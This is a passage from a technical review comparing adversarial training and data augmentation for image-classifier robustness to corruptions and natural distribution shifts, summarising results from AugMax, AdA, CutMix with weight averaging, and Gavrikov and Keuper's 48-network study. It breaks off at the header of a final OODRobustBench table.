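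In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study robustness to ImageNet-C corruptions by examining the network's internal units rather than its training pictures. They treat each unit, together with the calculations that feed it, as a pathway from the input. A pathway is robust if a corruption changes its output little relative to how much it changes the picture. In a ResNet-18, the share of robust pathways fell from the early layers to the late ones. They also switched off half of the pathways in the first stage and refitted an output layer on clean pictures. The network lost less accuracy under corruption when they kept the more robust half.

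Their training method modifies this first stage during the first few passes through the data. It compares the pathways' outputs on clean and corrupted pictures and records the most stable set. It then keeps the more robust half of that set and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of the same filters. Training then continues as usual, and the finished network needs no extra computation.

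The table gives results before and after adding the method. The corruption columns are mean corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% → 74.5% | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 76.2% → 74.9% | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 80.7% → 79.5% | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |
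| ConvNeXt-base, modern training recipe | 84.0% → 82.9% | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |

Even among these mid-sized networks, the choice of network and general training recipe matters more than the new method. A modern recipe alone lowers ResNet-50's score from 76.7 to 66.5, a larger drop than AugMix produces.

The gains on ImageNet-C also carry over unevenly to the dissimilar corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar. ConvNeXt-base improves by about three points on both sets, but ResNet-50 with AugMix improves by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C and gets slightly worse on ImageNet-C-bar.

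## Methods that combine adversarial search with augmentation

Several groups have tried to make training pictures both varied, as random augmentation does, and difficult, as adversarial training does. Some use an adversarial search to choose a transformation, such as a rotation by a certain angle, instead of changing individual pixels. Others use ordinary adversarial training and also augment each picture at random, as Kireev and colleagues did by combining RLAT with AugMix.

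Choosing transformations adversarially is difficult because PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to whatever it changes, and many image operations, such as reducing the number of colour levels, have no useful gradient. The methods differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### Worst-of-k rotations and shifts

The simplest method needs no gradient. It draws k random combinations of a rotation and a shift for each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. Each combination has only three numbers (the angle and the two distances), so ten draws cover the possibilities far better than ten random draws of changes to 3,072 pixel values would.

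The same procedure can serve as a test. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, applied a worst-of-10 attack of this kind to the CIFAR-10 test images. An ordinarily trained network classified 30.3% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 54.3% after training with AugMix and 63.2% after training with AugMax, their own method.

### AugMax: random operations, adversarial mixing

AugMax keeps AugMix's random choice of operations and strengths but searches for the most damaging way to blend the results. The blend depends on only four numbers: the weights of the three chains, and the share m of the original picture. The blended picture changes smoothly with these numbers, so the program can compute gradients for them even if the operations themselves have none. It does the following:

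1. Build three chains of random operations, as in AugMix.
2. Draw a random m and three random scores p, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1: wᵢ = exp(pᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(pⱼ).
3. Change m and p in the direction that raises the loss, keeping m between 0 and 1. Repeat this five times on ImageNet and ten times on smaller data sets.
4. Train on both the original picture and the final blend, with a consistency term that also covers an ordinary AugMix copy.

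Equal scores give each chain a weight of one third. If the first chain produces the picture the network handles worst, the search raises that chain's score. An increase of 1 brings the chain's weight to about 0.58.

AugMax also changes the network. Batch normalisation, a standard component, rescales the values in each channel using their mean and variance over a batch of pictures. Wang and colleagues argue that AugMax pictures vary too much for this to work well. They therefore keep separate batch statistics for clean and AugMax pictures and apply instance normalisation, which rescales each picture by its own statistics, to half of the channels.

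The two changes need separating, because the better normalisation also helps AugMix. The table gives corruption accuracy for a WideResNet-40-2, averaged over three runs:

| Blend | Normalisation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (AugMix) | Ordinary batch | 89.01% | 64.56% |
| Random (AugMix) | Separate batch | 89.11% | 64.07% |
| Random (AugMix) | Separate batch and instance | 89.74% | 65.02% |
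| Adversarial (AugMax) | Separate batch | 89.60% | 65.06% |
| Adversarial (AugMax) | Separate batch and instance | 90.67% | 66.35% |

AugMax beats standard AugMix by 1.66 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.79 points on CIFAR-100-C. With the same normalisation for both methods, the adversarial blend accounts for 0.93 and 1.33 of those points respectively, so the search adds about one point. A ResNeXt-29 gained more from the full method, 3.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, while a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C gained only 0.4 points, from 34.6% to 35.0%, and lost as much on clean images.

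A further experiment gave the search control over different things. It used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Training | What the search controls | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 78.0% | 48.5% |
| AugMix | Nothing | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| AugMax | Blend | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| AdvMix | Strength of each operation | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| AdvMax | Strengths and blend | 56.6% | 38.7% |
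| PGD | Pixels | 60.9% | 47.7% |
| AugMix and PGD | Pixels | 61.7% | 51.4% |

Choosing the angles and distances by search gave worse results than drawing them at random, and choosing everything by search gave worse results than ordinary training. This is probably because the search keeps selecting the same extreme transformations, which removes the variety that makes AugMix work. The last two rows are probably weak evidence about adversarial training in general. Their low clean accuracy suggests a large radius, whereas RLAT with tuned limits improved AugMix on both data sets that Kireev and colleagues used.

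### Searching the weights of an image-to-image network

DeepAugment alters photographs by distorting an image-processing network at random. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, replaced the random distortion with an adversarial one and called the method AdversarialAugment, or AdA. For each picture, PGD changes the weights φ of the image-processing network to raise the classifier's loss:

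max over δ of ℓ(c_{φ+δ}(x), y; θ), where ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ν‖φᵢ‖₂ in every layer i

Here c_φ is the image-processing network and ν limits the relative change to each layer. At the usual setting, ν = 0.015, a layer's weight vector can change by at most 1.5% of its length. Even a change this small can sometimes ruin an image, so the method also reduces the change whenever a standard measure of structural similarity to the original falls below a threshold.

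As with pixel changes, a low worst-case loss guarantees a low average loss, provided that the image-processing network can produce the corruptions that will occur and that none of its allowed outputs changes the true label. A random method such as DeepAugment relies instead on its own distribution resembling the real one. Calian and colleagues found that the networks reproduced most of the corruptions they checked but did poorly on snow and brightness, so the first condition holds only partly. That condition may not be essential, because AdA still cut the error on CIFAR-10-C snow from 15.6% to 9.3%.

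The comparison with DeepAugment is the fairest test of the search, because both methods distort the same type of network. These are error rates on CIFAR-10-C for a ResNet-50, with a second average that leaves out the three kinds of noise:

| Training | All corruptions | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| AugMix | 13.1% | 11.8% |
| AdA | 12.5% | 9.3% |
| DeepAugment, one copy per picture | 11.7% | 11.5% |
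| DeepAugment, ten copies per picture | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| AdA and AugMix | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| DeepAugment (ten copies) and AugMix | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| All three | 7.8% | 7.5% |

AdA has a lower average error than a single random copy when noise is excluded, but ten random copies have a lower average error than AdA with or without noise. Combining AdA with AugMix gives the lowest error without noise, so the adversarial search finds useful images that random distortion misses. Adding AdA to ten random copies and AugMix reduces error by only 0.3 points.

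On ImageNet-C, with images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, adding AdA to DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the mean corruption error from 70.1 to 67.4. The whole improvement came from JPEG compression, where the error fell from 72.0% to 44.8%. The average error over the other 14 corruption types rose slightly, from 52.9% to 53.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 71.6% to 67.3%.

Although AdA never trains on pixel attacks, it gives some protection against them, but far too little to count as a defence. On CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, the full combination kept 13.9% accuracy, compared with 0.5% without AdA.

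### An adversarial spatial transformer

Rotations, shifts, stretches and slants have usable gradients. A spatial transformer is a small network that takes a picture as input, outputs the six numbers that define such a transformation, and resamples the picture accordingly. *Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains one against the classifier. The classifier learns to give the original and the transformed picture similar probabilities, while the transformer learns to make those probabilities differ. Reversing the sign of the gradient before it reaches the transformer allows a single backward pass to update both.

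They tested it on domain generalisation, in which a network trains on several kinds of picture and then has to classify a kind that it has never seen. The data set, PACS, has 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. Each column gives accuracy on one kind after training on the other three, for an AlexNet pre-trained on ImageNet:

| Transformations | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Photographs | Average |
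|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour | 71.4% | 72.4% | 71.4% | 90.2% | 76.4% |
| Random geometry | 71.1% | 72.4% | 67.0% | 91.4% | 75.5% |
| Adversarial geometry | 70.9% | 73.5% | 69.7% | 90.8% | 76.2% |
| Random colour and random geometry | 73.1% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 91.6% | 76.5% |
| Random colour and adversarial geometry | 74.0% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 91.2% | 77.4% |

Adversarial geometric changes beat random ones by 0.75 points when used alone and by 0.96 points when combined with random colour changes. Most of the 0.96-point gain comes from sketches, where adding random geometric changes to colour changes lowers accuracy. The figures are averages of three runs, but Xiao and colleagues don't report the spread, so a difference of under one point is weak evidence.

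The advantage disappeared when training could also use unlabelled images from the target domain. Random colour changes alone reached 92.29%, and adding the adversarial transformer gave 92.28%. But on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the transformer alone usually beat the full set of random operations, even though it never changes colours.

### Traffic signs in snow and rain

All these methods search among generic transformations. A developer who expects snow can instead train a network to add snow to clean pictures, and then search among the kinds of snow it can produce. Robey, Hassani and Pappas proposed this approach, called model-based robust training, in 2020. The network, called a variation model and written G(x, z), takes a clean picture x and a list of numbers z that determines how the snow looks.

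Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, used it to compare random and adversarial choices of z. Random training draws one z per picture, worst-of-k training draws ten, and adversarial training takes ten PGD steps in z. The classifier is a small network with two convolutional layers, trained on 19,610 clear pictures of traffic signs in 14 classes and on altered copies. The tests cover five levels of snow and rain, with 3,334 pictures at each level.

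The table gives results at the most severe level, with the variation model also set to that level during training:

| Training | Accuracy, snow | Calibration error, snow | Accuracy, rain | Calibration error, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | under 70% | 30–32% | 57.9% | over 30% |
| PGD on pixels, 8/255 | under 70% | 30–32% | 54.0% | over 30% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 32% | 29.7% | 54.6% |
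| Variation model, random | 76.1% | about 20% | 59.2% | 20–22% |
| Variation model, worst of 10 | 76.2% | about 20% | 59.5% | 20–22% |
| Variation model, adversarial | 75.8% | about 20% | 62.8% | 20.6% |

Adversarial search did no better than a single random draw in snow, but it gained 3.6 points in rain. Networks trained with milder rain did better in severe rain, and the gap between the two methods was similar, with 66.1% for random draws and 70.2% for adversarial search.

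Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained each network five times and tested the differences between the best random and the best adversarial version at the highest severity. Of the four differences, only the one in rain accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.016). The differences in snow accuracy (p = 0.65) and in calibration (p = 0.59 in snow, 0.34 in rain) could easily be due to chance. A standard correction for running four tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which the rain result would narrowly miss.

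The results therefore do not clearly justify using adversarial search instead of random sampling here, especially since each adversarial training step needs about ten times as many passes through the variation model. Starting the search from the worst of ten random draws gave 60.1% accuracy in severe rain, lower than the plain adversarial search.

The variation model did much better than the generic methods, AugMix and pixel-level PGD, mainly because it had learned what this weather looks like and they had not. Their settings may also have put them at a disadvantage, since AugMix ran without its consistency term and the PGD radius of 8/255 is well above the best one for corruptions on CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size. In an earlier study by three members of the same group, which used simple brightness and contrast changes, AugMix matched or beat the model-based methods on accuracy.

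### Robust overfitting

Augmentation can also address robust overfitting in adversarial training that aims to withstand attacks rather than corruptions. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising late in training while accuracy on attacked test images falls. Ordinary training often shows no such decline in test accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the decline typically begins soon after the program reduces the learning rate, the size of each weight update. Rice, Wong and Kolter, who described the problem in 2020, recommended early stopping, which means checking adversarial accuracy on held-out pictures during training and keeping the weights that did best. Rebuffi and colleagues show that the decline disappears when training includes 500,000 extra pictures with automatically assigned labels.

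Three groups tried using augmentation in place of extra data, without success. Their methods included Cutout, which blanks out a square of the picture, and MixUp, which blends two pictures and their labels. These slowed or stopped the decline in adversarial accuracy during training, but the best adversarial accuracy reached was no higher than with simple cropping and early stopping.

### Weight averaging makes augmentation useful

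Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation pays off if the final network uses an average of the weights over many training steps. After each step, the program updates the averaged weights θ′:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.999, this covers roughly the last thousand steps. Their best augmentation was CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes the labels to match. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a WideResNet-28-10, under AutoAttack combined with a further strong attack:

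| Augmentation | Single set of weights | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Cropping | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.5% |

CutMix is slightly worse than cropping when neither uses averaging, but three points better when both do. This is because averaging works like a vote among the networks from different moments of training, which helps most when they are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, adversarial accuracy stays level late in training, and on 10,000 test pictures each of three snapshots made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. With cropping alone, the later snapshots have already declined, so including more of them eventually makes the averaged network worse. The best τ for cropping was 0.9925, which averages over roughly the last 130 steps, whereas CutMix kept improving with longer averages.

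Using CutMix instead of cropping raised the adversarial accuracy of a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, from 57.17% to 60.07% and its clean accuracy from 86.0% to 87.3%. In the small ResNet-18, CutMix raised adversarial accuracy from 50.5% to 52.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 80.6%.

The gain depends on the augmentation and the data. MixUp added only 0.9 points over cropping, and it worked best when the blend stayed close to one of the two originals. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys local detail that robust networks need, while pasting a patch leaves the detail inside each region intact. CutMix gained 0.5 points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that often contain several digits, so a pasted patch easily makes the label ambiguous.

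### Gains from augmentation alone

*Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) obtained gains without weight averaging by designing the augmentation for adversarial training. Li and Spratling first checked an earlier claim that AutoAugment greatly improves robustness. Under AutoAttack, training with AutoAugment gave an adversarial accuracy of 48.71%, hardly above the 48.21% from mirroring, cropping and early stopping. The earlier work found a larger gain because it tested with a weaker PGD attack.

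They then varied two properties of the augmentation separately. Hardness is how much an augmentation lowers the adversarial accuracy of a network trained without it. Diversity is how many different alterations the augmentation can produce at a given hardness, and it increases with more types of operation, more places to apply them or a wider range of strengths.

Harder augmentation generally reduced robust overfitting, though a few operations, such as colour changes and shifts, behaved differently at some levels. Increasing hardness raised adversarial accuracy up to a limit that depends on the size of the network. Clean accuracy usually began to fall before that limit, and beyond it both fell. This fits the CutMix results, where the small network lost clean accuracy as it gained robustness, while the larger ones gained robustness without that loss. More diverse augmentation generally improved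 both kinds of accuracy. For example, blanking out a square at a random place worked much better than blanking out the same place throughout training.

Their augmentation is therefore meant to be very diverse and moderately hard. Its main new part, Cropshift, cuts rows and columns from the edges of a picture and moves what remains to a random position. At strength 8, it removes eight rows and columns in total, for example one column on the left, four on the right and three rows at the top. The full scheme, IDBH, also mirrors pictures, changes colours or shapes, and erases a random rectangle. With IDBH, adversarial accuracy at the end of training was clearly higher than the baseline's best value under early stopping, and weight averaging improved it further. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) supports this result, reporting that networks trained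 with IDBH did best in the final phase of training for every loss function tested.

The two accounts largely agree, and both find that Cutout and CutMix do not beat the simple baseline on their own. They differ on whether averaging is necessary. The evidence favours Li and Spratling, because averaging is necessary for CutMix but not for an augmentation whose hardness suits the network.

### How often to augment

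Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, object that most studies of newer augmentations also apply classical ones, such as mirroring and rotation, and fix the share of images they alter. They trained ResNet-18 networks with each of five newer methods, with and without the classical operations, and varied the augmentation probability from 10% to 100%. They tested four methods on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the fifth, which adds generated images, only on CIFAR-10.

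Used alone, MixUp and CutMix made networks easier to attack, and the effect grew with the probability of applying them. Cutout reduced robustness slightly at any probability. Classical augmentation improved robustness substantially, but the improvement was smaller when MixUp or CutMix was added. The methods that reduced robustness most also produced more irregular decision boundaries, and small random perturbations changed the predicted label more often.

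These networks had ordinary rather than adversarial training, and the attacks were very weak (1/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.1 in L2), so the results don't contradict the gains from CutMix inside adversarial training. They still give developers good reason to tune the augmentation probability and test each augmentation separately. Classical operations also matter a great deal in adversarial training, since cropping accounts for more than 11 points in the results of Rebuffi and colleagues without averaging.

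### Generated training images

Generated images soon produced larger gains than altered copies of training images. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) added generated images in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the CutMix study. Without outside data, they reached 64.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, four points above the best result with CutMix alone.

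By 2025, the leading CIFAR-10 networks had passed 70% adversarial accuracy at the same radius. The number of generated pictures used in training has also grown. Some of the robust networks that Bai and colleagues fine-tuned in 2025 had trained on 20 to 100 million. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports results with up to 50 million and finds that quantity still matters. Its method also uses the internal values of the diffusion model that generates the pictures as an extra training signal for the classifier. This improved clean and adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, whereas some other remedies for robust overfitting reportedly reduce clean accuracy when training already includes generated pictures.

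The 60.07% score is therefore mainly of historical interest, but the finding about weight averaging is still useful to developers who cannot generate or train on millions of images.

### AdvProp: separate statistics for adversarial pictures

AdvProp uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images, not to resist attacks. Each training step includes both clean images and adversarial versions of them. The two groups have different means and variances inside the network, so shared batch normalisation layers may suit neither. AdvProp therefore uses separate normalisation layers for each group and shares all other weights. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

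Kireev and colleagues compared AdvProp with their tuned adversarial training on CIFAR-10. AdvProp reached 82.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, almost the same as plain L-infinity training (82.7%), which used no clean images and no separate batch-norm layers. L2 training and RLAT both did slightly better. Adversarial training can therefore reach similar corruption accuracy without separate batch-norm layers, provided that the developer tunes the radius. AdvProp did better on clean images, scoring 94.7% against 93.3% for L-infinity training.

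AdvProp takes up to 50% longer to train than plain adversarial training with the same number of adversarial examples. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) shortens training by turning only a small part of each batch into adversarial examples.

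## Robustness to shifts found in real data

Most of the results so far come from test images that a program has altered. In use, a classifier must also handle photographs that differ from its training images for ordinary reasons, such as a different photographer, viewpoint or choice of objects. Methods that help with noise and blur do little for most of these shifts. The main exceptions are shifts to paintings, sketches and similar pictures, which show familiar objects without their usual textures.

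### Effective robustness in 204 networks

Taori and colleagues tested 204 pre-trained ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. The networks include 78 with ordinary training, 86 modified to improve robustness (through adversarial training, special augmentation or a changed architecture) and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. The natural shifts include ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, frames from two video collections, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from 113 ImageNet classes in varied scenes.

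They judge each method by its effective and relative robustness, which in symbols are:

effective robustness: ρ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − β(acc₁(f′))

relative robustness: τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

acc₁ and acc₂ are clean and shifted accuracy, f is the network without the method, f′ is the network with it, and β is the curve for ordinary networks. Taori and colleagues obtain β by converting each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)) and fitting a straight line. The conversion stretches the scale near 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about 17 times as much as a rise from 60% to 61%.

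If f lies on the curve, the two quantities are linked:

ρ(f′) = τ(f′) + β(acc₁(f)) − β(acc₁(f′))

A method that lowers clean accuracy, as adversarial training usually does, can have high effective robustness without being more accurate on shifted pictures.

For ordinary networks, clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and very well on ObjectNet (0.95). Most robustness methods leave networks close to the curve that relates the two accuracies for ordinary networks. Among the more accurate networks, the main ones above the curve were trained on much more data, and they were only one or two points above it. The drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is not simply due to harder pictures, because people label the old and new test sets about equally well.

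Taori and colleagues also checked whether effective robustness to synthetic changes correlates with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The correlation was weak for the average over corruptions (r = 0.24) and absent for PGD attacks (r = −0.05). Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted accuracy on natural shifts better than others. But networks trained on those two corruptions did not have substantial effective robustness on new data sets.

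These networks date from 2020 or earlier, and the seven natural shifts cover only a few of the ways real data differ. The results are still strong evidence against treating a high corruption score as a sign of general robustness.

### Neighbouring video frames

Adversarial training looks best on a worst-case test that resembles an attack but uses only unaltered video frames. Two neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person, yet a network may label one correctly and the other wrongly. The testers take one frame from each video, then look for the nearby frame that the network handles worst.

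Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. Most other robustness methods showed no benefit. However, the relative robustness of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. They lost less accuracy between neighbouring frames, but their accuracy was so much lower to begin with that an ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the worst frames. A developer who needs stable predictions across a video might value the smaller loss, but would get more errors overall.

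### Paintings, toys and sketches

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that DeepAugment helps on ImageNet-R, and Taori and colleagues confirmed this with their own measure, effective robustness. DeepAugment combined with AugMix has an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Among methods that do not reduce clean accuracy much, only networks with extra training data score higher. AdvProp reached an accuracy of 57.8%, the highest of any network without extra data, and an effective robustness of 7.5 points.

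One adversarially trained network with added denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. By the formula above, about 17 of the 22.7 points reflect its lower clean accuracy, if the matching ordinary network lies on the curve. The remaining 5.7 points are a real gain, though the denoising layers may account for part of it.

This gain seems to contradict the result of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R. Tests of a single architecture at several perturbation radii show that adversarial training can produce either a gain or a loss.

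### One architecture, 48 ways to train it

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained without outside data. They ran every test on the same system with the same image preparation, because differences in resizing or decoding can change scores. These controls make their results the closest available comparison of adversarial training and data augmentation on natural shifts.

The table gives accuracy for nine of the networks. The ImageNet-C column gives average accuracy over all 19 corruptions, and the last column gives accuracy under a PGD attack with an L-infinity radius of 0.5/255. "Modern recipe" is a general-purpose training procedure from the software library TorchVision.

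| Training | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Sketch | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 63.1% | 0.0% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial, L2, 0.25 | 74.1% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 42.0% | 38.2% | 25.3% | 61.2% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity, 1/255 | 72.0% | 59.2% | 2.2% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 24.5% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 41.9% | 2.1% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 18.6% | 52.6% |
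| Noise | 67.2% | 54.7% | 2.4% | 44.4% | 36.6% | 20.0% | 48.3% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 65.4% | 3.7% | 50.8% | 41.0% | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| NoisyMix | 77.1% | 64.3% | 3.3% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 31.2% | 50.7% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 63.7% | 3.9% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
| Modern recipe | 80.3% | 69.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 41.6% | 28.4% | 39.9% |

The training method affects accuracy on ImageNet-V2 mainly through its effect on clean accuracy. All nine networks lose between 10.8 and 13.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, whereas they lose between 16 and 35 points on ImageNet-C. Compared with ordinary training, DeepAugment with AugMix raises accuracy by 18 points on corrupted pictures but by only half a point on ImageNet-V2.

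The same combination gains much more on renditions (10.6 points on ImageNet-R) and sketches (8.5 points on ImageNet-Sketch), with almost no change in clean accuracy.

Adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 raises accuracy on ImageNet-R by 4.8 points, but a radius of 8/255 lowers it by 1.3. Small radii also slightly improve accuracy on sketches, while accuracy on ImageNet-V2 falls roughly as clean accuracy does. As with corruptions, the radius suited to defending against strong attacks is too large for most other purposes.

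Augmentation does better than adversarial training on the natural shifts. AugMix and NoisyMix both beat all 14 adversarially trained networks, whatever their radius, on each of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-R, AugMix leads the best adversarially trained network by less than 0.1 points and NoisyMix leads it by 4.8.

The comparison is not perfectly even, because the adversarially trained networks share one set of training settings while the augmented networks come from many groups. AugMix, for example, trained for 180 passes through the data. Longer training probably explains little of the difference, though. The study includes PixMix networks trained for 90 and 180 passes, and the one trained longer scored 0.7 points higher on ImageNet-V2 and 0.4 points higher on ImageNet-R.

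The attack column overstates how well augmentation protects. The attack's radius is only half a colour level, and each of its 40 steps is four times as long as the radius, so clipping sends almost every pixel value straight to the edge of its range. Rusak and colleagues reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to about the same accuracy, 18.1%, with roughly half this radius. An attack with smaller steps might therefore cause more errors. Even under this attack, the best adversarially trained network is nearly 16 points more accurate than NoisyMix.

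Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy on ImageNet correlates strongly with accuracy on most of the other tests (0.79 on average), and that accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar correlates slightly more strongly (0.83). Taori and colleagues report weak correlations, but between effective robustness scores, which exclude the influence of clean accuracy, so the two findings are consistent. ImageNet-C-bar may therefore help a developer choose between networks, but a method that raises the score on it does not necessarily improve accuracy on a new set of ordinary photographs.

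### Shape and texture

A common explanation for gains on paintings and sketches is that ordinary networks recognise objects by texture, which these pictures lack. Researchers test this with pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, out of all decisions that match either the shape or the texture, and it averages 0.96 in people.

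Gavrikov and Keuper measured a shape bias of 0.21 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training raises it steadily, to 0.45 at an L-infinity radius of 1/255 and 0.72 at 8/255. As the radius grows, accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylised pictures first rises and then falls. It is highest when the network relies on shape and texture about equally. This partly fits the explanation, since a network that ignores texture also loses useful information about photographs.

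However, shape bias does not explain augmentation's lead. NoisyMix has a shape bias of only 0.32 but beats every adversarially trained network on ImageNet-R. A network trained only on stylised pictures has a shape bias of 0.81, but it scores 40.2% on ImageNet-R and 60.2% on clean pictures. On ImageNet-A, the networks with large gains all rely strongly on texture, including the one trained with the modern recipe, which has a shape bias of 0.17.

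The results for fine detail are similarly mixed. Adversarially trained networks can hardly classify pictures when a filter has removed the broad patterns and left only fine detail. Among all 48 networks, those that could classify such pictures even slightly tended to be more accurate on every group of tests except attacks, although the benefit soon levelled off. Ignoring fine detail may protect a network from noise and attacks, but some of that detail evidently helps with new pictures.

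Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single preference of this kind predicts how well a network generalises. They measured correlations, so even the clearer patterns do not establish what effect directly changing a network's shape bias would have.

### Text and handwritten digits

*Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of changing the training data on two language tasks and one image task. In language inference, a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In question answering, it finds the answer in a passage.

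For text, a transformation has to preserve meaning. Gokhale and colleagues used EDA, a method that makes small edits such as replacing words with synonyms. They also tried adding data sets from other sources, and filtering, which removes the 90% of examples that are easiest to answer from superficial cues. The table gives accuracy on test data from the original source and the average on other sources or specially designed tests:

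| Training data | Inference, original | Inference, other | Questions, original | Questions, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original source only | 89.6% | 61.7% | 63.8% | 32.9% |
| With EDA | 87.2% | 63.1% | 63.8% | 32.4% |
| With other data sets | 87.8% | 63.3% | 65.1% | 42.7% |
| Filtered to 10% | 62.6% | 65.8% | 49.6% | 21.4% |

Augmentation helped slightly with inference but not with questions, where adding data from other sources raised scores by almost ten points. The real variety between sources is evidently hard to imitate with small edits to sentences. Filtering helped with inference but seriously hurt performance on questions.

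Gokhale and colleagues also report that augmentation makes the language networks more robust to altered text, but the gains are small. On the inference task, average accuracy over six kinds of alteration rose from 79.65% to 79.97%, but one of the six, EDA, was also used in training. Without EDA, the averages are 81.2% for ordinary training and 81.1% for augmentation. On the question task, a gain of about 0.7 points remains when EDA is left out. On both tasks, an attack that searches for damaging word changes needed slightly more attempts against the augmented networks. None of the language networks had adversarial training, so these results do not show whether it works better than augmentation for text.

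The image task does allow a comparison, although the paper's labels obscure it. Its "data augmentation" method, M-ADA, searches for changes that raise the loss, which makes it a form of adversarial training. Its "debiasing" method, RandConv, passes each picture through a layer with random weights and trains the network to give the different versions similar predictions, which makes it data augmentation. The networks learned from 10,000 MNIST digits and then had to recognise coloured digits, house numbers and synthetic digits:

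| Training | MNIST | Coloured digits | House numbers | Synthetic digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 58.1% | 33.9% | 45.9% |
| M-ADA (adversarial) | 99.3% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 49.0% |
| RandConv (random) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 55.0% | 63.4% |

Both methods helped, but random changes helped more on all three new data sets, while M-ADA did best under attack. RandConv suits this test particularly well because it alters colour and texture, which are among the main differences between plain MNIST digits and the new ones. The result supports choosing augmentation when a developer can guess what will change, but gives less reason to expect the same advantage under an unfamiliar shift.

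### Attacks on shifted pictures

An attacker may also target a network whose inputs have already shifted. Adversarial accuracy is usually measured on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, so it does not measure how well a defence works against attacks on foggy pictures or pictures from a new collection.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust networks under two kinds of shift. To test dataset shift, they applied the kind of attack used in training to pictures that came from a natural shift or had one of the 15 common corruptions. To test threat shift, they applied six unfamiliar attacks to the original test pictures. Two of these attacks change the radius or the norm, and the other four recolour the picture, distort its geometry or limit the change by a perceptual distance.

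The table gives the average fall in adversarial accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns give the highest adversarial accuracy the current trend would allow. Li and colleagues estimate this limit by extending the trend in a straight line to a network with perfect adversarial accuracy on the original pictures.

| Networks trained for | Fall, dataset shift | Fall, threat shift | Average fall | Limit, dataset shift | Limit, threat shift |
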